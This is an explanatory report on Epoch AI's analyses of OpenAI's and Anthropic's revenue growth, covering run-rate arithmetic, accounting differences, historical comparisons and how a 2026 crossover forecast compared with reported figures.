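# Epoch AI's analyses of OpenAI and Anthropic revenue growth

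## How does Epoch AI measure the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic?

Epoch AI is a non-profit research institute that collects data on artificial intelligence, including the computing power behind the leading models and the revenue of the companies that make them. In 2025 and 2026 it published a series of short analyses of revenue growth at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI executives founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models. Both companies sell monthly subscriptions and charge businesses by usage for access to their models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. In *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), Epoch AI explains that it is interested in these companies because they improve their models by buying more computing power and labour, and because their revenue is a measure of how much AI already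 affects the world.

Epoch AI has business ties to some of the companies it measures. It became an independent organisation in early 2025 and is funded by donations and paid commissions (Epoch AI, 2026). OpenAI commissioned one of its mathematics benchmarks, and Google DeepMind commissioned a report on AI in 2030. Epoch AI's revenue figures come from public sources, because little else was available for most of this period. Anthropic published no full accounts until 26 October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for a stock market listing, and the public learned of OpenAI's audited results for 2025 only through the press.

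### Run rate and booked revenue

Most of the revenue figures in circulation are run rates, also called annualized revenue, which scale the revenue of a recent short period up to a full year. In *Anthropic’s Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued*, Peers loosely describes a run rate as the last month's revenue times 12. A company that took in $1 billion in August has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it earned far less over the previous twelve months.

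According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, OpenAI calculates its run rate by multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13. Willison (2026), quoting Reuters Breakingviews, reports that Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription income. Both methods scale revenue to about a year, so they introduce little distortion themselves. But a $100 million burst of usage within the four-week window adds $1.3 billion to the run rate, whether or not the customers come back.

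Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is a narrower measure that counts only income from stable sources such as subscriptions, not one-off deals. Epoch AI expects the two measures to be similar for most AI companies, and press reports often use the terms interchangeably. Booked revenue, by contrast, is the revenue a company recorded over a past quarter or year.

For a fast-growing company, booked revenue is much smaller than the run rate at the end of the year, and under steady growth the relation is exact. Suppose the run rate grows by a factor g over the year and ends it at R. When a fraction t of the year has gone by, the run rate is R × g^(t − 1), which starts at R/g and climbs to R. Booked revenue is the integral of that expression from t = 0 to t = 1:

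booked revenue = R × (1 − 1/g) / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the run rate triples, this gives (1 − 1/3) / ln 3, or about 61% of the closing run rate. A company that doubles in a year books 72%, and one that grows tenfold only 39%.

OpenAI's figures for 2025 are very close to the tripling case. RTÉ, relaying a report in The Information, put the company's run rate at the end of that year at $21.4 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's audited revenue as $13.07 billion, which is 61% of that. The match is partly luck, because OpenAI's run rate more than tripled in 2025. Digital Watch's *OpenAI’s revenue almost doubles to $10 billion* puts the starting run rate at $5.5 billion in December 2024, while OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave $6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025*. Those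 starting points imply that the run rate grew by a factor of 3.6 to 3.9, which would make revenue 55–57% of the year-end run rate. Income outside the run rate may explain some of the difference, since the $10 billion run rate that OpenAI announced in June 2025 excluded Microsoft's licensing payments and one-time deals.

Anthropic fits the formula less well. In *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, 龙 reports in Chinese that the company booked nearly $4.6 billion in revenue for 2025, citing a draft prospectus that Reuters obtained. That is about half of its closing run rate of roughly $9 billion, whereas steady growth from $1 billion to $9 billion would have produced only 40% of that rate. Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* puts Anthropic at $5 billion by July, compared with about $3.6 billion under steady growth, so the company spent more of the year at a high rate of sales than the formula assumes.

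### The AI Companies database

Epoch AI bases its trend lines on figures in its AI Companies database, which it launched on 30 September 2025 and, according to its *Leading AI companies*, last updated on 23 November 2026. You, Croxton and colleagues (2025) describe the database's structure in *AI Companies Documentation*. At launch it covered seven companies and held 30 revenue reports. Each report has its own record, with the date the figure applies to, the date the source appeared, a link, the type of revenue and, often, the sentence that states the figure.

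Each record also has a confidence rating. "Confident" means a specific figure from a primary or official source. "Likely" means a credible secondary source, typically a news story based on an insider or a leaked document, and "Uncertain" covers weaker claims. For example, the record for OpenAI's 2022 revenue is rated "Likely". It gives $28 million for the full year, is dated 31 December 2022, and cites a story that The Information published eight months later.

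Epoch AI uses only public material, so that anyone can trace a figure to its source. It names The Information, Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times among its main outlets, alongside the companies' own statements. Epoch AI cannot audit the figures it collects, and it warns that no single data point is fully reliable, since companies sometimes make false claims and may differ in their accounting. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it* that, in his experience, leaked figures hardly ever match the ones that companies publish once they go public.

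The database also has a field for revenue "normalized to annual", which can hold a run rate, a quarter's revenue times four, or the booked revenue of a whole calendar year. For a company that triples its revenue every year, by the same arithmetic as above, a quarter's revenue times four is about 13% below the run rate at the quarter's end, and a full year's booked revenue is 39% below the run rate at the year's end. Fitting a curve to the field without checking the type label can therefore mix figures that aren't comparable.

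### The half-yearly estimates for 2023 and 2024

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated the revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for each half of 2023 and 2024. It counted only sales of a company's own models to outside customers. This excluded Microsoft's income from reselling OpenAI's models, which may have been the largest stream of AI revenue at the time, and whatever Google gained by using its models in its search engine.

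Epoch AI used scattered press reports to estimate monthly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic, then added up the months. For Anthropic, it fitted a single exponential curve to four reported figures. For OpenAI, it fitted two exponential curves, because revenue jumped when the company began charging for ChatGPT in February 2023. One covers August 2023 onwards. The other covers February to August 2023, and Epoch AI chose it so that revenue for the whole of 2023 added up to the reported total of $1 billion.

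Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty in its results with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly altered inputs. In each of 1,000 runs, it shifted the date of every report (by up to about two weeks either way, in 90% of draws) and its amount (by up to 30%), then fitted the curve again. The spread of the curves gave the confidence interval. The press reported no revenue figures for Anthropic between October 2023 and January 2025, while its run rate rose almost ninefold, so the simulation also varied how early or late in that period the growth came.

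Google DeepMind publishes a revenue figure, £1.5 billion for 2023, but this is payment from other parts of Google for research and development and has no clear link to sales, so Epoch AI estimated revenue from usage instead. It compared the Gemini chatbot with ChatGPT and Claude on monthly app users, app downloads and visits to the chat website, and assumed that Google earned about as much per unit of usage as OpenAI and Anthropic did. The geometric mean of the three results was its estimate of subscription revenue at the end of 2024. For API sales, it made the same kind of comparison using visits to each company's API documentation. For earlier months, Epoch AI assumed that revenue had changed in line with the usage measures, and set subscription revenue to zero before April 2024, when the free trial of Gemini's first paid plan ended.

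The estimate depends mostly on the assumption of equal revenue per unit, which Epoch AI allowed to be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. Comparisons with outside estimates support that caution. The differences were 0% to 15% for OpenAI and Anthropic but 48% to 85% for Google DeepMind, though some of the outside DeepMind estimates may measure something other than customer sales. The DeepMind series is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

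### Reported run rates to August 2025

The table below gives the main public revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, in billions of dollars. It draws on Epoch AI's notes, Digital Watch, Gülen's *How Anthropic managed to triple its revenue in 5 months* (2025), and a chart that the infographics site Voronoi made from Epoch AI's data.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 0.21 | | Epoch AI |
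| August 2023 | 1.0 | | Epoch AI |
| October 2023 | 1.3 | 0.10 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2023 | 1.6 or 2.0 | | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |
| Early 2024 | | 0.087 | Voronoi |
| June 2024 | 3.4 | | Epoch AI |
| September 2024 | 4.0 | | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | 5.5 | | Digital Watch |
| January 2025 | | 0.875 | Epoch AI |
| March 2025 | | 1.4 | Epoch AI |
| June 2025 | 10 | 3 | Digital Watch; Gülen |
| July 2025 | | 5 | Epoch AI |
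| August 2025 | 13 | | Epoch AI |

The finer details of such a table may be unreliable. This one shows Anthropic's run rate falling between October 2023 and early 2024, but more likely one of the two reports was off, or someone rounded about $87 million up to $100 million. At this scale of growth, an error of that size hardly shows on a chart, but it can matter a good deal at the start or end of a trend line.

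### Fitting a trend to OpenAI

Epoch AI's main result for OpenAI is that revenue grew by a factor of 3.2 per year from the end of 2023 to August 2025. Epoch AI got this figure by choosing between two fits to OpenAI's run rates from March 2023 on. The first was a single exponential trend, which has a constant growth factor and appears as a straight line on a logarithmic chart. The second was two such lines that meet at a breakpoint, a date when the growth factor changes but revenue does not jump.

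The bent line will always fit at least as well, because it has more freedom. To decide whether the improvement was worth having, Epoch AI used the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), a score in which lower is better:

BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L

Here n is the number of data points, k is the number of quantities estimated from them, and L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the curve. The bent line has two more quantities to estimate than the straight one, a second growth factor and the date of the bend. With ten data points, for example, these add 2 × ln 10, or 4.6, to its score, so the bent line is preferred only if it makes the data more than ten times as probable as the straight line does.

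The bent line did best, with the breakpoint at the end of 2023. OpenAI's revenue grew 13.8× per year before that date (90% interval 9.5× to 20×) and 3.2× per year after it (3.0× to 3.4×). The first figure covers ten months in which a company with hardly any revenue started to charge for a very popular product. Epoch AI obtained both intervals by bootstrapping. It drew a new set of data points at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and refitted the curve, repeating this 5,000 times.

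Epoch AI wrote that, on this trend, OpenAI's revenue would pass $20 billion by the end of 2025. Five more months of growth at 3.2× per year would take it from $13 billion to about $21.1 billion, and the reported figure was $21.4 billion. This is a good result for a simple curve, though it covers only a short period.

The narrow interval still suggests more precision than the data can support, because bootstrapping measures how far the points scatter around the line and cannot detect that a point is wrong. Epoch AI's two notes give different values for the most important point, OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2023. The half-yearly estimates put it at $1.6 billion, while the trend analysis uses $2 billion, the figure that Friar later gave as well. Growth from $2 billion to $13 billion over 19 months is (13/2)^(12/19), or about 3.3× per year. Starting from $1.6 billion, the same calculation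 gives about 3.75×, well outside the interval. A fitted line would change less, since it uses every point and not just the two ends, but the difference is not trivial, because over two years 3.3× compounds to elevenfold growth and 3.75× to fourteenfold.

Growth estimates are less reliable over shorter periods. Epoch AI's launch post for the database had OpenAI starting 2025 at $5 billion, which makes its growth over the next seven months equivalent to 5.1× per year. With Friar's figure of $6 billion, the rate is 3.8×. Much of the apparent acceleration or slowdown within a single year could be due to rounding.

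### Gross and net reporting

Sales through cloud providers also complicate Epoch AI's comparison of the two companies, because this revenue can be counted in two ways. Both companies sell some of their models through these providers, which rent out computing power and include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The provider collects the customer's payment and keeps part of it. Under gross reporting, the AI company counts the full payment as its revenue, while under net reporting it counts only its own share.

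If a customer spends $100 on an Anthropic model through a cloud provider, Anthropic reports the sale gross: it records $100 of revenue and enters the provider's cut as a sales and marketing cost. Reuters calculated that this cut averaged about 16 cents on the dollar in 2025, which would leave Anthropic with about $84. OpenAI reports such sales net. If the customer spends $100 on an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, OpenAI records only its 20% share, or $20. OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its direct sales, but it reports that revenue before the deduction, according to The Decoder, so a $100 ChatGPT subscription counts as $100.

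Both methods comply with US accounting rules. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, the accounting professor Francine McKenna says that the choice depends on which company is the agent in the sale and which is the principal, meaning the one that controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the service. Anthropic regards itself as the principal, while OpenAI regards Microsoft as the principal for sales on Azure.

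Converting between gross and net reporting changes OpenAI's figures far more than Anthropic's. A source told Axios that net reporting would reduce Anthropic's run rate by 6–10%. The draft prospectus supports that range, since 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through Amazon and Google, and 16% of 47% is 7.5%. For OpenAI, every dollar booked from Azure represents five dollars of customer spending under the gross method. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, found that a version of OpenAI's run rate prepared for investors using Anthropic's method was two-fifths higher than the company's own. Exact conversion is difficult for outsiders because the revenue shares vary between partnerships.

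*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) mentions the difference in a note and adds the two run rates together as reported. Using the reported figures has little effect on Anthropic's growth factor. The share of its revenue that came through Amazon and Google rose from 32% in 2024 to 47% in 2025, so if the fee was 16% in both years, net reporting would have made its growth factor for 2025 only about 2.5% lower. The effect is much larger on comparisons of the two companies' revenue levels and on estimates of the crossover, the date when Anthropic's run rate passes OpenAI's. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected the crossover from the figures as each company reports them.

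## Has any company grown this fast before?

Revenue growth of 3.2× per year is not unusual for a start-up, but it is very rare for a company that already earns billions. After press reports that OpenAI expected its revenue to rise from $13 billion in 2025 to $100 billion in 2028, Epoch AI researcher Greg Burnham searched the past fifty years of US business for companies whose annual revenue had grown at a similar speed from $1 billion to $10 billion, or from $10 billion to $100 billion. He published his findings in Epoch AI's newsletter in October 2025.

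### From $1 billion to $10 billion

Burnham found four US companies that went from under $1 billion in annual revenue to over $10 billion in three years. Moderna sold a COVID-19 vaccine, Cheniere Energy opened terminals for exporting liquefied natural gas, Uber expanded smartphone ride-hailing from city to city, and Google sold advertising next to its search results. OpenAI is a fifth, with revenue of $28 million in 2022 and, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025.

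Of the four earlier companies, only Google later passed $100 billion in revenue. Neither Moderna nor Cheniere had passed $40 billion when The Decoder's *OpenAI needs new scaling laws* covered Burnham's analysis. Moderna's sales fell when the pandemic eased, and Cheniere, a gas exporter, can sell only as much as its terminals can handle.

The same article calls Google the closest software peer to OpenAI, and Google grew more slowly at this stage. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) puts Google's revenue at about $400 million in 2002 and $6 billion in 2005, so it grew 2.5× per year. OpenAI's revenue grew 3.5× in 2025, from a base nine times as large as Google's in 2002.

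### From $10 billion to $100 billion

By Burnham's count, seven US companies have grown from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual revenue within about a decade, and none did it in six years or less. The Decoder reports that Tesla and Meta were the fastest, at seven years each, and that Google took ten. According to Mordi, Epoch AI's chart of such companies also includes Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. OpenAI was planning to do it in about three years.

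This required revenue to grow just under 2× per year (the cube root of 100/13). Tesla and Meta averaged about 1.4× per year over their seven years. Burnham's nearest precedent for doubling at this size is Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. Its revenue slightly more than doubled in each of two successive years, starting from $28 billion.

Nvidia's growth makes OpenAI's target look less outlandish than the seven-year record does. A company that doubles its revenue every year from $13 billion reaches $26 billion after one year and $104 billion after three. Nvidia made the last two of those doublings, which add the most revenue, in two years. It took longer overall only because it grew slowly beforehand. But the same AI boom drove Nvidia's growth in those two years, so it is not an independent example.

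Anthropic also projected steep revenue growth. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* lists the yearly figures as $4.7 billion in 2025, $15.2 billion in 2026, $38.9 billion in 2027 and as much as $70 billion in 2028. Yearly growth would fall from 3.2× in 2026 to 1.8× in 2028. These were the company's most optimistic projections. Muppidi's *Anthropic Projects $70 Billion in Revenue, $17 Billion in Cash Flow* reports that the company had raised them by roughly 13% to 28% that summer. The table compares the two companies' projections with the past cases.

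| Company | Annual revenue | Years | Growth factor per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2002–2005 | $0.4 billion to $6 billion | 3 | 2.5× | Axios |
| Google, later | $10 billion to $100 billion | 10 | 1.3× | The Decoder |
| Tesla and Meta | $10 billion to $100 billion | 7 | 1.4× | The Decoder |
| Nvidia | $28 billion to over $112 billion | 2 | just over 2× | Burnham |
| OpenAI, projected 2025–2028 | $13 billion to $100 billion | 3 | 2.0× | The Decoder |
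| Anthropic, projected 2025–2028 | $4.7 billion to $70 billion | 3 | 2.5× | The Decoder |

### Could OpenAI reach its target?

The historical record was the main reason for doubt, and others had already raised it. *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!* (Battelle, April 2025) attacked an earlier OpenAI forecast of $129 billion in revenue for 2029. The forecast required revenue to more than double every year for five years from under $4 billion, which Battelle called "fantasy".

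It was also uncertain where the money would come from. OpenAI expected ChatGPT to bring in about half of its 2028 revenue, according to The Decoder. That would be about $50 billion, nearly four times the company's total revenue in 2025. The other half would probably have to come from advertising, shopping and the automation of office work, where OpenAI had little or no business. It had only recently begun to test advertising when Fortune (2026) reported on its finances in February.

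OpenAI could, however, slow down and still reach the target. Epoch AI (2025) had measured growth of 3.2× per year up to August 2025, well above the 2× required. If revenue tripled again in 2026, to $39 billion, growth of 1.6× per year would be enough for the remaining two years. In Battelle's example, OpenAI's growth in 2025 lowered the rate needed to reach the $129 billion forecast for 2029 to about 1.8× per year.

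OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that revenue could grow faster than the forecast. *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports* (Ma, 2025) describes a podcast whose host suggested that revenue might pass $100 billion in 2028 or 2029. "How about '27?" Altman replied. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's head, said on the same podcast that OpenAI had beaten every business plan he had seen from it. Nadella had a stake in OpenAI's success because Microsoft was a top investor, but he had also seen plans that outsiders had not. Altman conceded that revenue could fall short if OpenAI could not get enough compute, meaning the chips and data centres that run its models.

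By then, OpenAI had made commitments worth $1.4 trillion, much of it for compute. The Decoder writes that a miss might force OpenAI to rethink its deals with the chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and that the effects could spread because so many AI companies now depend on one another. Even a near miss would prove strong demand for AI, though high infrastructure costs could keep margins thin. Financing remains an open question despite strong sales. In December 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put the company's cash burn for the year roughly 80% above an earlier projection.

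### Problems with the comparison

Burnham looked only at US companies, and at least one foreign company grew faster than any on his list. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, grew its revenue from $1 billion in 2017 to $100 billion in 2023, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2025). That is an average of about 2.2× per year. So it took less than six years to go from $10 billion to $100 billion, which beats the record of Tesla and Meta. OpenAI's three-year plan would still be faster at that size, unless ByteDance did nearly all of its growing at the end.

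The list of seven also leaves out companies that never reached $100 billion, so it cannot give the odds that a company that has just reached $10 billion will get there. Estimating those odds would require counting all the companies that reached $10 billion and then stalled. The group of four is a little more useful here, because Burnham chose those companies for their early growth, regardless of what happened later. One of the four reached $100 billion, and it took a decade. Four cases are far too few to estimate a probability, but they do not suggest that fast early growth usually continues.

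Inflation is probably not a serious problem, because Burnham appears to have adjusted for it. Google's 2005 revenue of $6 billion reaches his $10 billion threshold only when converted to recent prices. US consumer prices rose by about two-thirds over the next twenty years.

The figures for past companies are booked annual revenue, while most figures for AI companies are run rates, which reach any given level sooner. By the formula in the previous section, the difference is about five and a half months for a company growing 3× per year and only slightly longer for one growing 2×. That matters little when comparing three years with seven. Burnham's starting point holds on either measure, because $13 billion was both OpenAI's run rate in August 2025 and almost exactly its booked revenue for that year.

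The head start matters more for claims about a few months of growth. In April 2026, Axios looked for a company from any era that had grown as fast as Anthropic at a similar size without relying on acquisitions or government contracts, and found none in technology, oil or wartime manufacturing. OpenAI came closest, with a run rate of about $25 billion against Anthropic's $30 billion. Other candidates were much smaller. Zoom roughly quadrupled its revenue during the pandemic, and the data company Snowflake had a run rate of just over $400 million and was growing by more than 100% a year when it went public.

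That search supports Burnham's finding, but one of its comparisons is misleading. Axios says Anthropic added almost four times as much revenue in one quarter as Google did in its three best years, based on the roughly $21 billion added to Anthropic's run rate and the $5.6 billion added to Google's annual revenue. But Google's revenue grew fifteenfold in those years, while Anthropic's run rate grew by a factor of 3.3 in the quarter. Anthropic still grew much faster per month, but by far less than the dollar amounts suggest.

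### The record after 2026

You and Bye judged that by August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both growing about as fast as any company of their size ever had, or faster. OpenAI's run rate had tripled in a year to over $40 billion. In its central forecast of May 2025, FutureSearch had not expected OpenAI to reach that level before mid-2027. Anthropic's run rate had gone from $9 billion to a reported $65 billion in seven months.

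You and Bye caution that a company can grow very quickly by taking customers from a larger rival, even in a slowly growing market. This could apply to Anthropic, which started far behind OpenAI and then overtook it. To remove this effect, they added the two companies' run rates together. The combined run rate tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first seven months of 2026. Customers switching between the two companies cannot explain this growth. OpenAI also tripled its own run rate while losing the lead.

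The combined base of $30 billion is close enough to Nvidia's $28 billion to compare their growth fairly directly. Nvidia took a year to slightly more than double, while the two AI companies together grew 3.5× in less time. The result holds after a rough conversion to booked revenue. You and Bye put the combined run rate at about $55 billion at the end of March. If the run rate grew steadily between the three data points, the companies would have taken in about $36 billion from January through July, twice the roughly $17.7 billion they booked in all of 2025. Nvidia started from a larger base of booked revenue, but it needed twelve months for a similar increase.

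OpenAI's own projections have moved in the same direction. In 2024 it expected to reach $100 billion by 2029, and a year later it expected to in 2028. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* described unverified projections of $105 billion by 2027, the year Altman had named on the podcast.

It is unclear whether the $105 billion is a run rate or booked revenue. OpenAI expected a run rate of $70 billion at the end of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026). Reaching a run rate of $105 billion at the end of 2027 would then take growth of only 1.5×, but to book $105 billion during 2027, OpenAI would have to more than double its run rate again.

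The newer projections imply a figure for 2028 only indirectly. According to Fortune, OpenAI expected in February 2026 that its revenue would exceed $280 billion in 2030. If revenue grew at a constant rate from $105 billion in 2027 to $280 billion in 2030, it would be about $145 billion in 2028, nearly 50% more than the target Burnham examined. This is a crude estimate, since the two projections are ten months apart and may not measure the same thing.

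Anthropic's projection has risen even more. The blog Live in the Future (2026) cites a Reuters report that the company's bankers, who have an incentive to choose a high number ahead of a share sale, were suggesting 2028 revenue of $190–200 billion to potential investors. That is nearly three times Anthropic's most optimistic forecast in 2025, which was $70 billion.

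## How well did Epoch's trend lines predict 2026?

In February 2026, Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI extended both companies' revenue trends to estimate when Anthropic would overtake OpenAI. Their central estimate was August 2026, with each company at a run rate of about $43 billion. According to the companies' reported figures, Anthropic was ahead by early April. OpenAI's revenue stayed fairly close to its trend line until September and then fell below it, while Anthropic's was far above its trend line for most of the year.

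### The February 2026 forecast

Emberson and Edelman fitted a single exponential trend to each company's run rates, starting when it first reported $1 billion. OpenAI's run rate had grown 3.4× per year since then (90% interval 3.3× to 3.6×) and Anthropic's 10× (8× to 12×). Both lines fitted the past data very closely.

The crossover date depends on the gap between the two companies and on how much faster the smaller one grows. If OpenAI has a run rate of O and grows by a factor p per year, and Anthropic has a run rate of A and grows by a factor q, they draw level after t years:

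t = ln(O / A) / ln(q / p)

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's reported run rate was $21.4 billion and Anthropic's was about $9 billion. With annual growth of 3.4× for OpenAI and 10× for Anthropic, the formula puts the crossover 0.80 years later, in mid-October 2026. Epoch AI's date was two months earlier because its fitted lines ran slightly below OpenAI's latest figure and slightly above Anthropic's. A difference of around 10% in the starting points can move the date that much, which helps explain why the 90% interval for the crossover was so wide, from February 2026 to April 2027.

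Even that interval accounts only for statistical noise in the data, and Epoch AI said that it was not an all-things-considered forecast. The calculation assumes that both growth factors stay constant and makes no allowance for competition, price changes, market limits or the operational problems of a company that grows tenfold in a year. In the newsletter version, Epoch AI called extrapolating recent trends "an aggressive way to forecast revenues".

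Anthropic's growth already showed some signs of slowing. In a second fit, with a breakpoint in July 2025, its run rate grew only 7× per year after that date, which moved the projected crossover to December 2026. The statistical comparison favoured this fit by 7 to 1, though Epoch AI described the evidence for a slowdown as weak.

The companies expected even slower growth. Reports from investors suggested that OpenAI was budgeting for growth of about 2.2× in 2026 and Anthropic for 4× at most. At those rates, starting from the run rates at the end of 2025, the crossover would come around the middle of 2027. Every reason for caution in the February note therefore suggested a date later than August.

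### The forecast against the reported figures

Anthropic disclosed a run rate of $30 billion in April, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI's last known figure at the time was $25 billion. The crossover therefore came about four months before Epoch AI's central date, within the 90% interval, and at a run rate well below $43 billion.

The gap then widened. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's run rate reached $65 billion at the end of July. In early August, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told staff that the company's run rate had hit $40 billion.

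The table compares the reported run rates with Epoch AI's trend lines, in billions of dollars. The trend values follow from the published growth factors and crossover dates, assuming each crossover happened mid-month. The Anthropic figure for September is an estimate, explained below.

| Date | OpenAI, 3.4× trend | OpenAI, reported | Anthropic, 10× trend | Anthropic, 7× trend | Anthropic, reported |
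|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 20 | 21.4 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Early April 2026 | 28 | 25 | 19 | 17 | 30 |
| End of July 2026 | 41 | 40 | 39 | 31 | 65 |
| End of September 2026 | 50 | 50 | 57 | 43 | about 71 |
| End of October 2026 | 55 | | 69 | 51 | 81 |
| End of November 2026 | 61 | 50 | 84 | 60 | |

OpenAI's figures match its trend line almost exactly in July and September, but OpenAI fell about 15% behind the line in the spring and caught up over the summer. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that the $10 billion was an increase of nearly 50% from the second quarter and a rebound from a period of slower growth. That implies second-quarter revenue of about $6.8 billion, an annual pace of $27 billion in mid-May, when the trend line was at about $32 billion.

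Anthropic's run rate was about 60% above Epoch AI's 10× trend line in April and two-thirds above it at the end of July. Over the first seven months of 2026, it grew at an annual pace of about 30×, well above the 12× upper end of Epoch AI's interval for the past trend. The 7× line was even further off, as the run rate at the end of July was more than double its value. The breakpoint model fit the second half of 2025 better, but the slowdown it detected did not last.

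By the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was only about 17% above the 10× line. Someone who checked the forecast only in February and November would have thought it quite good, but the line missed both the spring surge and the much slower growth that followed.

The companies' budgets were also too low. Anthropic booked $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than seven times its full-year 2025 revenue. 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏* relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI expected to book about $35 billion in 2026, or 2.7 times its 2025 revenue. However, if OpenAI's 2.2× budget referred to its run rate, it may turn out nearly right, because the run rate will have grown 2.3× over the year if it stays at $50 billion until the end of December.

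### How accounting affects the crossover date

Epoch AI's projection compares Anthropic's gross revenue with OpenAI's net revenue. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's run rate was close to $70 billion, but this figure turned out to have been prepared for investors using Anthropic's method. Nine days later, Mills reported that the run rate was $50 billion by OpenAI's own method.

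Raising OpenAI's whole trend line by the same factor, 1.4, would have moved the central date of the projected crossover from August to early December, a delay of ln 1.4 / ln(10/3.4), or 0.31 years.

The actual delay was probably shorter, because Anthropic was growing quickly in the spring. OpenAI's $25 billion becomes $35 billion by Anthropic's method, so Anthropic had not yet passed OpenAI when it announced $30 billion in April. But for the second quarter, Anthropic booked $11.6 billion, against about $9.5 billion for OpenAI after the same conversion, which suggests a crossover in April or May. The conversion factor of 1.4 dates from September and may have been different in the spring, when business customers made up less of OpenAI's revenue. According to the Bloomberg report that 董 relays, investors who tried to put the two companies' revenue on the same basis concluded that they had too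 little information to do it accurately.

The accounting method matters even more for the size of Anthropic's lead. At the end of September, the companies were almost level by Anthropic's method, with Anthropic at about $71 billion and OpenAI at about $70 billion. With both on a net basis, Anthropic would have had roughly $64–67 billion and OpenAI $50 billion, a lead of about 30%.

### Combined growth

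The combined run rate in the August update by You and Bye was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. They give growth factors of 3.1× for 2024 and 4.7× for 2025.

For 2026 they had only part of a year, in which the total rose to $105 billion. To compare this with the earlier years, they converted it to an annual pace. Growth by a factor of 3.5 in about seven and a half months gives:

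(105 / 30)^(12 / 7.5) = 3.5^1.6 ≈ 7.4

which matches their published 7.5× apart from rounding. The result is sensitive to the dates. Anthropic's $65 billion was its run rate at the end of July, and counting seven months instead of seven and a half raises the pace to 8.6×.

In a note, You and Bye pointed out that the fastest growth came early, so an annual pace of 7.5× also does not mean that revenue was on course to grow 7.5× in 2026. The combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter, then took around four months to nearly double again. They warned readers not to take these calculations literally, because the dates and amounts are too uncertain.

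The slowdown is much clearer in later figures. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, and OpenAI's was about $50 billion both a month earlier and a month later, so their combined run rate at the end of October was about $131 billion.

| Period | Combined run rate, start to end | Annual pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion to $6.5 billion | 3.1× |
| 2025 | $6.5 billion to $30 billion | 4.7× |
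| January to March 2026 | $30 billion to $55 billion | 11× |
| April to July 2026 | $55 billion to $105 billion | 7× |
| August to October 2026 | $105 billion to $131 billion | 2.4× |

Growth from August to October was slower than in either 2024 or 2025, but growth over the whole year will still be high. Even with no added revenue after October, the two companies' combined run rate would have grown 4.4× in 2026, almost as much as in 2025 and from a base more than four times as large.

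### The slowdown after July

The best evidence of Anthropic's slowdown is its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, which added third-quarter results. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts quarterly growth at about 47%, down from about 144% the quarter before. A year of growth at the newer rate would multiply revenue by 4.7, compared with 35 at the older rate.

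Booked revenue understates how abruptly growth slowed, because much of the increase between the second and third quarters came from growth that had already happened by the end of June. Comparing third-quarter revenue with the run rate gives a better idea. The $65 billion run rate at the end of July reflects sales over roughly the preceding four weeks, so it is centred on mid-July. Third-quarter revenue amounts to an annual pace of $67.8 billion, centred on mid-August, which is only about 4% higher a month later. Two months of growth at that rate would bring the run rate to about $71 billion at the end of September.

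Growth then picked up again. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) takes its figure from a later version of the filing. From the end of July to the end of October, the run rate grew by a factor of 81/65 in a quarter of a year, which gives an annual pace of:

(81 / 65)^4 ≈ 2.4

October alone gives a very different answer:

(81 / 71)^12 ≈ 4.9

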